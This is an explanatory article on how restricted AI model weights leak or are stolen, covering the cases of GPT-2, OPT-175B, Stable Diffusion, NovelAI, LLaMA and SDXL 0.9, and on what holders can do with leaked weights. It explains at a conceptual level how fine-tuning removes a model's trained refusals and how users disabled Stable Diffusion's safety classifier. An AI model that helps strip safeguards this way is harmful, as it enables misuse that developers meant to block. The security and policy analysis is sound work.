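# Leaked model weights: how restricted AI models get out and what attackers can do with them

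## What model weights are and how access to them is restricted

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training. Together with the model's code, they are all that anyone needs to run it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Others keep them on their own computers and let people use the model over the internet. Developers have also given copies to groups such as approved researchers or early customers, usually under a licence that forbids passing them on. Several models shared this way have ended up on public file-sharing networks. The best-known case is LLaMA, a language model from Meta that leaked in 2023. Anyone who downloads such a copy can study the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back.

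### What the numbers do

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review commissioned by governments, describes weights as the mathematical parameters that let a model turn inputs into outputs. During training, a computer runs enormous amounts of text or images through the model, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After a very large number of these steps, the developer saves the final weights to a file.

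A toy model with two weights, 2.93 and −1.88, illustrates what people do with a file of weights. The model takes two inputs, x and y, computes the score 2.93x − 1.88y, and refuses the request if the score is above 3. For x = 2 and y = 1, the score is 3.98, so the model refuses.

White-box access means being able to inspect the weights and compute with them. Someone with this access can see from the weights that lowering x is the quickest way to bring the score under 3. Black-box access means seeing only inputs and outputs, so the same person would have to try different values and compare the results. That takes a couple of tries with two weights, but a real model has billions of weights in many layers and usually returns only text, and its host can count the tries. With the weights, a single calculation shows how a small change in any part of the input would shift the output. The difference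 matters to honest users too. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) treats robust evaluation through black-box access as a method that researchers still have to develop, which helps explain why outside auditors ask for more access.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. Suppose someone trains the toy model on a few cases marked "do not refuse", and this lowers the first weight from 2.93 to 2.30. The score for the same request falls to 2.72, and the model now answers. Real fine-tuning changes a great many weights at once. Most fine-tuning is benign. Bengio and colleagues give the examples of adapting a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking.

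Quantisation means storing the weights at lower precision to save space. Four bits can represent sixteen values, for instance the whole numbers from −8 to 7. Rounded to whole numbers, the toy weights become 3 and −2, the score changes from 3.98 to 4, and the model still refuses. Practical schemes give each small block of weights its own scale, which makes the file slightly larger, and they reduce the model's accuracy somewhat.

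### How large the file is

The size of the file is the number of weights multiplied by the space each one takes. Developers commonly use 2 bytes (16 bits) per weight. The largest version of LLaMA had 65 billion parameters:

- at 2 bytes each, 65 billion × 2 = 130 billion bytes, or 130 gigabytes (GB);
- at 4 bits, or half a byte, 65 billion × 0.5 = 32.5 billion bytes, or about 33 GB.

The smaller file fits on a pocket drive. It takes about 45 minutes to download over a home connection of 100 megabits per second, and the larger file takes about three hours.

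The biggest models are now far larger. In 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. At 2 bytes per weight, the model takes up 5.6 terabytes and would take roughly five days to download on that home connection. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up 1.4 terabytes and would take roughly 31 hours. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND counted size as a help to defenders, because an unauthorised transfer of terabytes is easier to notice or block. Size helps much less when the developer has allowed the recipient to download the file.

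Using a model also takes more than having its weights file. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the release of a component from practical access to it, which for weights includes the computing infrastructure to run them. The 4-bit version of LLaMA fits on one chip with 80 GB of memory, and the 2-byte version needs two. Kimi K3 would need 18 of these chips at 4 bits per weight and 70 at 2 bytes, not counting working memory. Someone who has the weights can rent such machines, so the obstacles are money and skill.

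RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A model's weights are the product of that spending and of the data and research behind it. Someone who obtains the weights still needs the architecture, which is the plan for how the model combines its numbers, but an attacker might infer it from the structure of the weights. They also need computing power to run the model, which costs far less than training it. RAND put that cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

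### Hosted, gated and open

Developers can choose among many degrees of access. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) arranges them along a gradient, and Bengio and colleagues list seven, from models that outsiders cannot access to models whose weights, data and code are free for any use. Three forms of access matter for leaks, and they differ in who holds the weights file.

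| | Hosted access | Gated release | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can copy the weights | The developer, and any partner that runs the model | Every approved recipient, though the licence usually forbids passing copies on | Anyone |
| Who can modify the model | The host; users only as far as the service offers fine-tuning | Every recipient | Anyone |
| Who can monitor use | The host | Each recipient, for its own copy; the developer knows only who received one | Each holder, for its own copy |
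| Who can switch it off | The host, for one account or for everyone | Each recipient, for its own copy; the developer can end the licence but cannot delete the file | Each holder, for its own copy |

Under hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's or a partner's computers, and users send requests through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs connect to the model. The host can track what each account does and limit how fast it sends requests. Some hosts also sell fine-tuning, as OpenAI did for GPT-5. The customer gets a model that behaves differently, but the host keeps the altered weights.

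In a gated release, the developer gives copies of the weights to applicants it has approved, usually so that outsiders can find problems early. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes staged releases in which auditors and expert red-teamers, who attack a model to test it, get access before the general public. The approval step controls only who can download the weights from the developer. After that, a recipient's copy can do everything a published copy can, and only the licence and the recipient's care keep it private.

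That protection weakens as the list of recipients grows, because one leak is enough to defeat it. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the file, deliberately or through carelessness, independently of the others. With 100 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 500, it is over 99%. The 1% is only an assumption, and a more carefully chosen group would be less likely to leak.

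Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls such models "non-gated downloadable". Many still carry a licence, and Kimi K3's is restrictive. Such a licence limits what law-abiding users do with the model, but not who can get it. "Open-weight" is also distinct from "open source" because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data.

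### Why a leak cannot be undone

A leak makes a gated or hosted model nearly open-weight without the developer's consent. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host can monitor and rate-limit a model's use after release, detect and investigate abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards and withdraw the model. The developer has none of these powers over a downloaded copy. Its holder can fine-tune it, quantise it, build it into other software and pass on the result without the developer's knowledge.

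The first control to fail after a leak is the ability to recall the weights. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which they consider a significant barrier for casual users. Takedowns do little to stop a determined person, who needs only one copy that someone has saved or uploaded elsewhere. File-sharing networks make removal even harder because everyone who keeps the file can supply it to others.

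Developers also can't correct flaws in leaked copies of a model. The host of a model can fix a flaw for all users at once by replacing the version on its servers, but nobody can push a fix to a downloaded file. A developer that published its model can at least announce a better version and hope that people switch. After a leak, the developer doesn't know who holds the copies, and those people may prefer the flawed version.

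*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) observes that developers have no central point from which to monitor how people use downloaded weights. It suggests relying on indirect signals, such as how people abuse comparable hosted models and which modified versions appear in public. Developers can also embed identifying marks in the weights or the model's output, though these are harder to sustain once other people control the file. None of these methods lets a developer monitor a copy that someone runs privately.

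A hosted model's rate limits, account bans and filters for requests and answers are separate programs on the host's servers, so a leaked copy of the weights runs without them. The model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from training and is stored in the weights, so a leaked copy keeps it, but the holder can remove it by fine-tuning, as in the toy example.

A leaked model can therefore be less protected than one that its developer meant to publish. A developer planning an open release can remove dangerous material from the training data and test what happens when someone strips out the model's refusals. If it plans to host the model instead, it may rely on filters on its servers, which don't leak with the weights. Bengio and colleagues write that stolen closed models would carry the risks of open ones "but potentially without any of the mitigations".

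### Four failures that people confuse

News reports use "leak", "theft", "breach" and "unauthorised access" almost interchangeably. The words cover four events that call for different defences.

An approved recipient may pass the weights on. This is a leak in the strict sense, because the recipient held the file legitimately. LLaMA is the standard example. Such a leak can happen even if the developer's own security is perfect, so the remedies are to approve fewer recipients, bind them to stricter terms, or mark their copies.

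An employee may steal the weights. People who work on a model often need to run it, but that does not entitle them to take a copy. This kind of theft is easier to guard against than the loss of know-how. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) contrast weights, which a company can keep as a discrete file on secured servers, with research methods, which live in documents, conversations and people's heads. An engineer can remember an architecture but not 65 billion numbers. RAND adds that most work with a model does not require reading the full weights, so a company can give its staff interfaces that run the model but resist copying.

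An outsider may break in and steal the weights from the developer or from another company that holds a copy. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, as irreversibly leaked by 2024. The two findings are consistent only if leaks are counted separately from thefts.

In October 2026 intruders twice broke into the systems of Fireworks AI, a company that runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), the company said that the first breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. The intruders therefore reached customers' unfinished models, but it is unclear from the company's wording whether they took usable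 weights. The case also shows that the safety of a developer's weights depends on the security of every company that stores them.

Finally, an unapproved person may use a hosted model without obtaining its weights. This happened in 2026 with Anthropic's restricted model Mythos. It also happens in "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal a company's login credentials for a hosted model and resell the access. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Google's security firm Mandiant found such intruders ran up more than $100,000 in charges in a single day at some victims, and up to $1 million in total before someone revoked the access. The host can end the misuse by cancelling the credentials, and the intruder is left with no copy of the model.

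Distillation belongs to none of these groups, although officials and companies often call it theft. It means training a new model on the answers of an existing one, so that the new model picks up some of its abilities. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The weights of those models did not leak. A distiller gets a different model that imitates the original, and still has to pay to train it.

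## The first gated releases and leaks, 2019 to 2022

OpenAI published the weights of its first language model, GPT-1, but did not do the same for the full GPT-2 when it announced that model on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and had learned to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI would release only a much smaller version for the time being, because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online or automate spam and abuse. The company called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

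### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes, and the larger ones wrote more coherent text. It released the smallest first, then spent the following months looking for misuse before deciding whether to release the next.

| 2019 | Weights published | Weights still withheld |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion |
| May | 355 million | 774 million and 1.5 billion, which OpenAI now shared with partners |
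| August | 774 million | 1.5 billion, which partners could still use |
| November | 1.5 billion | None |

Anyone could download the published versions, but OpenAI gave only its partners access to the larger ones. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's account of the process, lists four partners. Cornell University studied how readily people believe machine-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested how well software could detect the model's text after fine-tuning. Some partners may never have held the weights, because OpenAI gave them a copy under a legal agreement, a secure interface for generating text, or both.

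Under the agreement, a partner could use the model only for the research it had specified, and could not pass it to third parties or use it commercially. The partner had to update OpenAI every four weeks and submit manuscripts for a safety review 30 days before sending them to a publisher. The agreement limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's, so a university that signed it had good reason to guard the model.

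These terms took extensive negotiation. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues also warned that adding partners makes a premature release through "hacks and leaks" more likely. If each recipient has the 1% chance of a leak assumed earlier, the chance of at least one leak among four partners is about 4%. The real risk also depends on how many people at each university can copy the file.

Keeping the weights private could not stop others from training an equivalent model. OpenAI reported in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, described one such attempt in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019). Leahy planned to publish the weights but decided against it after talking to other researchers. In an *Addendum*, Leahy judged the model less dangerous as a text generator than even the smallest GPT-2. Leahy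 still thought someone could save a lot of computing by starting from its weights.

In August, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University announced in *OpenGPT-2* that they had replicated the largest version of GPT-2 and put their weights online, more than two months before OpenAI published its own. They pointed out that delaying a release protects people only if the model is hard to replicate.

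A story attributed to the developer Shawn Presser, that OpenAI's own 1.5-billion-parameter weights leaked before OpenAI released them, cannot be confirmed. In the notes to *llama-dl* (2023), a script for downloading LLaMA, Presser recalls that people once called the largest GPT-2 dangerous. In an interview with The Verge (2023), Presser mentions distributing it for a chess project. Presser does not claim in either text that it leaked. OpenAI wrote in August 2019 that nobody had yet publicly released a model of that size. The Brown replica, which people could download before the original, may have caused the confusion.

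When OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation and found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, but this had declined by mid-May, and the people involved showed little technical skill. In a Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of the largest model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, which suggests that the last increase in size made little difference.

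Researchers at Middlebury fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the text generated by the largest GPT-2 model, but the company considered that rate too low to rely on the detector alone.

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues concluded that staged release mainly affects attackers with low or moderate skill. They expected motivated groups to replicate GPT-2 whether or not OpenAI published it, and they acknowledged that states and sophisticated criminals are hard to observe. The lack of visible misuse is therefore weak evidence that the delay worked. Attackers may also have ignored GPT-2 because the text it produced was too poor to be useful to them.

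### OPT-175B, shared on request

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) recounts that OpenAI and much of the industry kept their weights closed from GPT-3 onwards. Outsiders could at most pay for hosted access to some of these models. In May 2022, Meta offered an alternative with OPT, a family of language models. The largest, OPT-175B, had 175 billion parameters and performed about as well as GPT-3.

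Meta published the versions of its OPT model with up to 66 billion parameters and shared the largest on request. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) lists who could apply: people affiliated with academic, government or civil society organisations, and staff of industrial research laboratories. Successful applicants got the weights themselves, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Meta wanted researchers to measure the model's limitations before companies deployed such systems widely. Sharing one trained model would also spare other laboratories the cost and emissions of training their own.

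Restricting access to OPT-175B mattered because the model had few safeguards of its own. Zhang and colleagues found that it was more likely to produce toxic text than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM. They knew of methods for reducing this but chose not to apply them, since their main goal was to replicate GPT-3. A leaked copy would have lacked even the trained refusals that later models have.

The evidence that OPT-175B stayed private is indirect. In March 2023, when Meta had been offering the model for ten months, the news site Vice described the LLaMA leak as the first time a major technology firm's proprietary model had leaked to the public (quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). Vice could have missed an obscure upload of OPT-175B, but it would probably have noticed a widely shared copy.

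The reason OPT-175B stayed private is less clear. Meta's approval process probably does not explain it, because the company used a similar one for LLaMA, which leaked about a week after its announcement. The model's size may have helped. At 2 bytes per weight, OPT-175B takes up 350 GB and needs at least five chips with 80 GB of memory each, more than twice as many as the largest LLaMA. Hobbyists could also legally download the 66-billion-parameter version, so they had less to gain from a leak. Both explanations are guesses, but if they are right, the model stayed private partly because few people without access wanted it.

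### Stable Diffusion reaches 4chan

Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text descriptions, was small enough to run on a home computer with a good graphics card. In August 2022 the company Stability AI opened what it called the first stage of the model's release. According to its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, researchers with access could get the weights from the hosting platform Hugging Face, and a public release would follow soon.

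AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* records that the model's weights reportedly leaked on 4chan, an anonymous message board, where people used the model to make pornographic deepfakes of celebrities. The database dates the incident to 17 August, at least five days before Stability AI released the model to everyone on 22 August, according to Willison (2022) in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* puts the public release 12 days after the company first offered a hosted version. The most likely source of the leak is an approved researcher, since researchers were the outsiders Stability AI had offered the weights to, but this is an inference.

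The early leak on 4chan changed little about what users could eventually do, because Stability AI was about to release the model to everyone. The standard package included a classifier to block unwanted images, but users could disable it, as ActuIA reported.

A staged release is useful only if the developer can still change its plans after hearing from the first users. OpenAI kept that option for nine months with GPT-2, and said in August that it could still withhold the largest version if a partner found something alarming. Stability AI lost that time once the Stable Diffusion weights were on 4chan, because it could no longer decide whether the public got the model.

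### NovelAI's stolen model

NovelAI is an online service for generating text and images. Its developer, Anlatan, kept the image model on its own systems. The usual account is that an intruder took the model from the company's code repositories in October 2022, and that hobbyists then merged it into models they shared freely.

A takedown notice from Anlatan, dated 30 November 2022 and published by GitHub (2022), confirms part of this. The company complained that a user had posted links to "leaked proprietary software" along with a copy of its internal server code. The original code was in a private repository that the user had no permission to access. Anlatan added that this was the second time it had caught the same user distributing its "model and development code". The notice does not give the date of the intrusion, explain how the files got out or mention merged models.

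Merging would make a stolen model very hard to remove. The simplest kind of merge averages the corresponding weights of two models with the same architecture. If the first weight is 2.93 in one version of the earlier toy model and 2.30 in another, an equal merge sets it to 2.615. The merged model behaves somewhat like both originals, but its file matches neither, so a search for exact copies will not find it. Someone can then merge it with a third model. It is uncertain how many community models contain NovelAI's weights, and the notice contains nothing that would help count them.

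Even the unaltered files were difficult to contain. The notice lists one repository and 23 forks, which are copies that other users had made under their own accounts. GitHub requires a complainant to identify every fork separately, and it first contacted the owners so they could make changes. The repository names contain "4chan" and "lowvram", which suggests that someone had adapted the software for graphics cards with little memory. Removing a page of links also does not delete the linked files.

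The case seems to conflict with the finding by Bengio and colleagues that no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed. Anlatan stated under penalty of perjury that its notice was accurate, and the notice describes people distributing its model without permission. This is good evidence that the company lost control of its weights, but weaker evidence that an outsider stole them, because the notice does not specify whether an intruder, an employee or a contractor first took them. Bengio and colleagues may have applied a stricter standard of confirmation, or focused on leading general-purpose models.

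### Application forms, licences and reputation

Developers in this period mainly tried to choose trustworthy recipients and give them reasons to follow the rules. An application form lets a developer check who someone is and where they work, but the developer learns little from it about how carefully that person will store the weights or whether they believe everyone should have them. Stable Diffusion is the clearest test of this screening, and if an approved researcher leaked the weights, the screening failed within two weeks.

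Screening also creates a conflict of interest, because a developer can favour applicants who are unlikely to criticise it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" should choose who gets early access, so that auditors could publish unflattering results without fear of losing that access. Such a board would probably admit a wider range of people, which would improve the testing but also put more copies into circulation.

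A licence works best when the developer can identify the recipient and the recipient has something to lose. Both were true of GPT-2's partners, which were named institutions with unlimited liability, and no leak from them is known. Stability AI was in a weaker position because anonymous 4chan users had signed nothing, and suing a researcher over a model that became free days later would have achieved little. It is unclear whether OPT-175B's licence deterred anyone, since the model's size alone may have done so.

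Researchers also have to protect their reputations, because someone known to have leaked a model may not receive another. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues suggested vetting participants once and then giving them several models under the same terms. This was meant to reduce negotiation, but it would also make leaking riskier, since the culprit could lose access to every model at once. Leahy's decision not to publish shows that informal pressure can work even on someone who has signed no agreement.

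The NovelAI leak tested none of these measures, because its developer, Anlatan, had no approved recipients. Anlatan relied on the security of its repositories and, after that failed, on copyright law. Unlike a licence, copyright gave it a claim against people it had never dealt with, but it still had to find each copy. Reputation is even harder to use after a leak. It deters only people who expect to be caught, and when many recipients hold identical files, a copy on a public forum does not reveal whose it was.

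## The 2023 leaks of LLaMA and Stable Diffusion XL

On 24 February 2023, Meta (2023) announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights to researchers under a noncommercial licence and decided on applications case by case. The same groups could apply as for OPT-175B. Meta's reasoning was also similar, in that it argued that few researchers had the computing power to train or run large models, and that this slowed work on the models' bias, toxicity and false statements.

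People outside the approved group had more reason to want LLaMA than OPT-175B. According to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on many benchmarks. At 2 bytes per weight, that version takes up 26 GB and fits on a single data-centre chip, which people could rent for a few dollars an hour. Meta had also let the public download most sizes of OPT, but hobbyists had no authorised way to get any of LLaMA's four sizes.

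### From a download link to 4chan

Instructions on Meta's repository page, titled *LLaMA*, directed applicants to a Google form. Successful applicants received an email with a signed URL, a web address containing a code that lets the server verify that Meta issued it. They copied the address into a short script, which downloaded the weights. Such an address usually works for anyone who has it until it expires or the issuer cancels it, so a recipient could share LLaMA by forwarding the address.

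About a week after the announcement, a 4chan user called "llamanon" posted a torrent link in a chatbot thread on the site's technology board. The link let people download the weights over a file-sharing network.

News reports differ by a day on when llamanon posted the torrent. The Verge and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* date the post to Friday, 3 March, while Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* gives about 9:45 pm Indian time on Thursday, 2 March. Time zones do not explain the difference, because it was still Thursday morning in the United States. Most likely llamanon posted the torrent on 2 March, six days after the announcement, and the other outlets gave the date on which it spread widely.

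On 3 March someone also opened a pull request, a suggested change that a project's owners can accept or reject, to add the torrent to Meta's own LLaMA page on GitHub. In the title, the user advised Meta to "save bandwidth by using a torrent", and they included a link to Meta's application form, apparently to mock it. A second pull request offered a torrent with another set of weights.

Shawn Presser, the developer mentioned earlier in connection with GPT-2, helped the files spread faster. Under the name shawwn, Presser posted the full transcript of an interview with The Verge. In it, Presser describes starting the torrent, seeing that it would take more than 16 hours, and looking through the files that had already arrived. One of them contained the download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, who had apparently included it by accident. The link still worked, and Presser used it to download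 the weights from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes per second. At 2 bytes per weight, the four models total about 236 GB, which would take around 18 minutes to download at that speed.

Presser publicised the link, and Meta disabled it within two hours. Presser then spent 90 minutes copying the files to a storage service that doesn't charge for downloads. Distributing files this large to thousands of people would normally have cost a lot of money. He also changed the download script to use the new copy. Meta could disable the link because it pointed to Meta's servers, but it had no control over the torrent or Presser's copy. Meta may also have been able to identify the leaker from the link.

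### Meta's statement and takedown requests

Meta would not tell The Verge whether the files were genuine or where they came from. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer with access to the official version, compared it with the leaked files and found that they matched. Joelle Pineau, the managing director of Meta AI, said in a press statement that LLaMA was "not accessible to all" and that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process".

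This describes the people who downloaded the torrent, since they had never applied for access. It does not describe the leaker if Presser is right that Meta approved that person and sent them a link. In that case, the leaker broke the licence after being approved, which is harder to prevent with a better application form.

Vice's report on the leak included a longer version of the statement. Meta described its handling of LLaMA as consistent with how it had shared earlier language models and defended the strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Guzman (2023), in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate*, reported that the company would not end its open research practices.

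Meta tried to remove copies of the LLaMA weights. On 6 March it asked the hosting platform Hugging Face to take down uploaded weights, and Hugging Face complied. Clement Delangue, the platform's chief executive, shared a notice that listed Meta's request as a complaint about "unauthorized distribution". He also warned users not to upload the weights. On 20 March Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a script that downloaded LLaMA from an unofficial copy. GitHub removed the script the next day.

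These requests made LLaMA harder to find on the websites most developers use. They had no effect on the torrent, which Analytics India Magazine found was still working several days after the leak.

### Reactions to the leak

The cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish blamed Meta, predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts" and called open-sourcing the models a terrible idea. Meta had not open-sourced LLaMA, but Ladish's wording reflects the view, which the leak supports, that releasing a model to a large group of approved researchers can soon amount to releasing it publicly.

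Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all". The general public still had little access to LLaMA, while malicious people could find and download it. Law-abiding researchers without approval also had little access, because they had no licence to use the leaked model. Publishing weights openly at least gives honest users the same access as everyone else.

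Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more worried about later models. He argued that nobody knew everything these models could do, so each one that spread widely raised the chance that someone would discover a dangerous ability. He expected this to push policy towards controlling both the models and the computers that train them. Anthropic keeps its weights closed, so such a policy would have hurt it less than it would have hurt Meta.

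Stella Biderman, the director of EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its own models, criticised the leak for a different reason. She feared that companies would trust academics less and become more reluctant to share weights with them. On this view, the leak mainly harmed the researchers whom the gated release was meant to help, including those who had followed the rules.

Biderman also doubted that many people could use the largest model, which had 65 billion parameters, because few owned the hardware. This was true, but the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, was already becoming easier to run. Analytics India Magazine reported that it initially needed close to 30 GB of graphics memory, about what 7 billion weights take up at 4 bytes each. Over the first weekend, users got it running on a single consumer graphics card by storing the weights at lower precision, and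 one person ran it on an ordinary processor at several words a second. 4chan users wrote a step-by-step guide for others.

The skill needed to use LLaMA also fell. Many early users thought it was a poor model because its answers rambled or repeated themselves. Presser traced much of this to the settings Meta's sample code used to pick each next word. Presser changed those settings, added a penalty for repetition, judged the output to be close to GPT-3's, and published the corrected code. LLaMA was still a raw text predictor untrained for conversation, so using it as a chatbot took further fine-tuning, which other developers soon did.

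Supporters of openness expected more good than harm. Di Ferrante thought freely available models would keep OpenAI and a few other companies from monopolising the technology. Presser looked forward to assistants that run on a person's own computer and read their email without sending it to a company. Presser acknowledged that criminals could use such a model to phone elderly people and trick them into giving up their bank details, but thought most would lack the talent and patience.

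The researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use for some time, yet they knew of no documented cases. They defined malicious use narrowly, excluding students who cheat and websites that fill up with AI-written spam, because the people responsible do not intend harm. Their observation is also limited as evidence about LLaMA because they made it within days of the leak, before anyone had much chance to misuse the model or detect misuse.

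### What the senators asked Meta

On 6 June 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread widely, and that it seemed not to have assessed the risk properly beforehand. The company's vetting and safeguards "appear to have been minimal", according to a press release from Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). The senators asked for answers by 15 June.

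Meta appears never to have published a reply. Its other statements answer only parts of the main questions.

| The senators' question | What Meta has said publicly |
|---|---|
| How many researchers did Meta approve? | It received more than 100,000 requests for access; it has not said how many it approved |
| How did Meta select and vet them? | It listed the eligible groups and promised to decide case by case |
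| What safeguards did it use to keep the model from spreading? | It announced a noncommercial research licence, and it sent the download links by email |
| Did it consider hosted access instead? | It argued that restricted access makes models harder to study, without discussing this option for LLaMA |

In their last question, the senators asked whether Meta had considered offering an API instead of releasing the weights, or a "sandbox" in which researchers would run LLaMA in an environment that Meta provided. They accepted that a full copy of a model lets researchers do things that closed systems make difficult. An ordinary API would not have let researchers examine the weights or change them freely. A sandbox could have allowed much of that work while keeping the weights on Meta's computers, but Meta would have had to build it and pay for the computing.

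The senators also complained that LLaMA would answer requests that ChatGPT refused. Their example was a request for a note pretending to be from someone's son and asking for money. Meta had not trained LLaMA to refuse such requests. That training would have deterred some casual users, but others could have removed the refusals by fine-tuning.

According to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but told employees that Meta remained committed to an "open science-based approach" to AI research. Several experts defended the company. Christopher Manning, the director of the Stanford AI Lab, acknowledged that people could use LLaMA for spam and disinformation but did not consider the risk unacceptable, because the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were more capable. He added that withholding LLaMA would have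 made little difference, since a research institute backed by the United Arab Emirates had since released Falcon, a better model with 40 billion parameters.

By Manning's reasoning, a secure release of LLaMA would have kept the public from getting such a model for about three months, until Falcon came out. That is a small gain if the danger is permanent, though it could matter to a developer that needs time to prepare defences. The argument also depends on someone else releasing a comparable model, which Meta could not have counted on in February.

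Vipul Ved Prakash, co-founder of the AI company Together, had earlier worked on anti-spam systems. He thought spammers would ignore LLaMA because they had much cheaper ways to write messages. This argument answers fears of bulk spam better than it answers Ladish's warning about personalised messages, where a language model saves more work. Together was developing its own open models, so it had an interest in the outcome. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute worried less about the questions than about the implied threat. Thierer argued that such pressure could lead companies to stop hosting open models even if Congress never passed a law.

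### Meta publishes Llama 2

A week after the letter, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* relayed a report that Meta wanted to let businesses use the next version of LLaMA. On 18 July, Meta (2023) released Llama 2 free for research and commercial use, in versions with up to 70 billion parameters. The release included the weights of the raw models and of versions fine-tuned for conversation. In the same announcement, Meta said it had received more than 100,000 requests for the first LLaMA.

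Meta no longer tried to limit the weights to researchers. It argued that thousands of developers could test the model, find its faults and help fix them. It also did more to prepare the model for public use. Internal and external testers attacked the conversational versions with harmful prompts, and Meta used such prompts in further training and documented known problems. Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023) notes that Meta's acceptable use policy restricted illegal uses, harassment and fraud.

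Meta's *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023) reports more than 150,000 download requests in the first week. The first LLaMA took up to five months to attract 100,000 requests. The comparison is rough, because businesses could use Llama 2 and AI was getting more attention by then. Still, demand clearly extended far beyond the researchers who had been eligible before.

It is uncertain how much the leak influenced this decision. Meta did not mention it in the Llama 2 announcement, and credited the enthusiasm of researchers who had built on the first version. The leak may have made another gated release look pointless, because Meta had taken on the risks of an open model while businesses could not legally use it. But Meta might have published Llama 2 anyway. It had favoured openness before the leak, and the senators noted that its chief AI scientist considered open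 models important to the company's commercial success.

Blumenthal returned to the subject at a hearing on 25 July, saying that Meta had released the first version without much thought about risk but had documented its safety work better for the second (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified that the open models released so far posed relatively limited risks. He was concerned about what such models might be able to do in two or three years, especially in biology, because their developers could no longer change them or cut off a user. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio agreed that openness had served science well, but wanted governments to define which systems were too dangerous to release.

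### SDXL 0.9 leaks before its open release

In June 2023, a few weeks before Meta published Llama 2, Stability AI began a gated release of SDXL 0.9, a preliminary version of its new image generator, Stable Diffusion XL. The company wanted feedback from researchers to refine the model and planned to publish version 1.0 in mid-July. Everyone else could use version 0.9 through Clipdrop, the company's hosted service.

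Researchers applied for the weights through Hugging Face and had to log in with an academic email address. Such an address confirms little more than a connection to a university, which may give addresses to thousands of students as well as its staff. It doesn't show how carefully an applicant will store the weights.

The *SDXL 0.9 Research License Agreement* was stricter than Stability AI's screening of recipients. It limited them to noncommercial research and barred them from distributing, publishing or hosting the weights without written consent. A breach ended the licence automatically. Recipients also had to cover Stability AI's losses from legal claims caused by their violations. This could be expensive for a leaker, but only if Stability AI could identify them.

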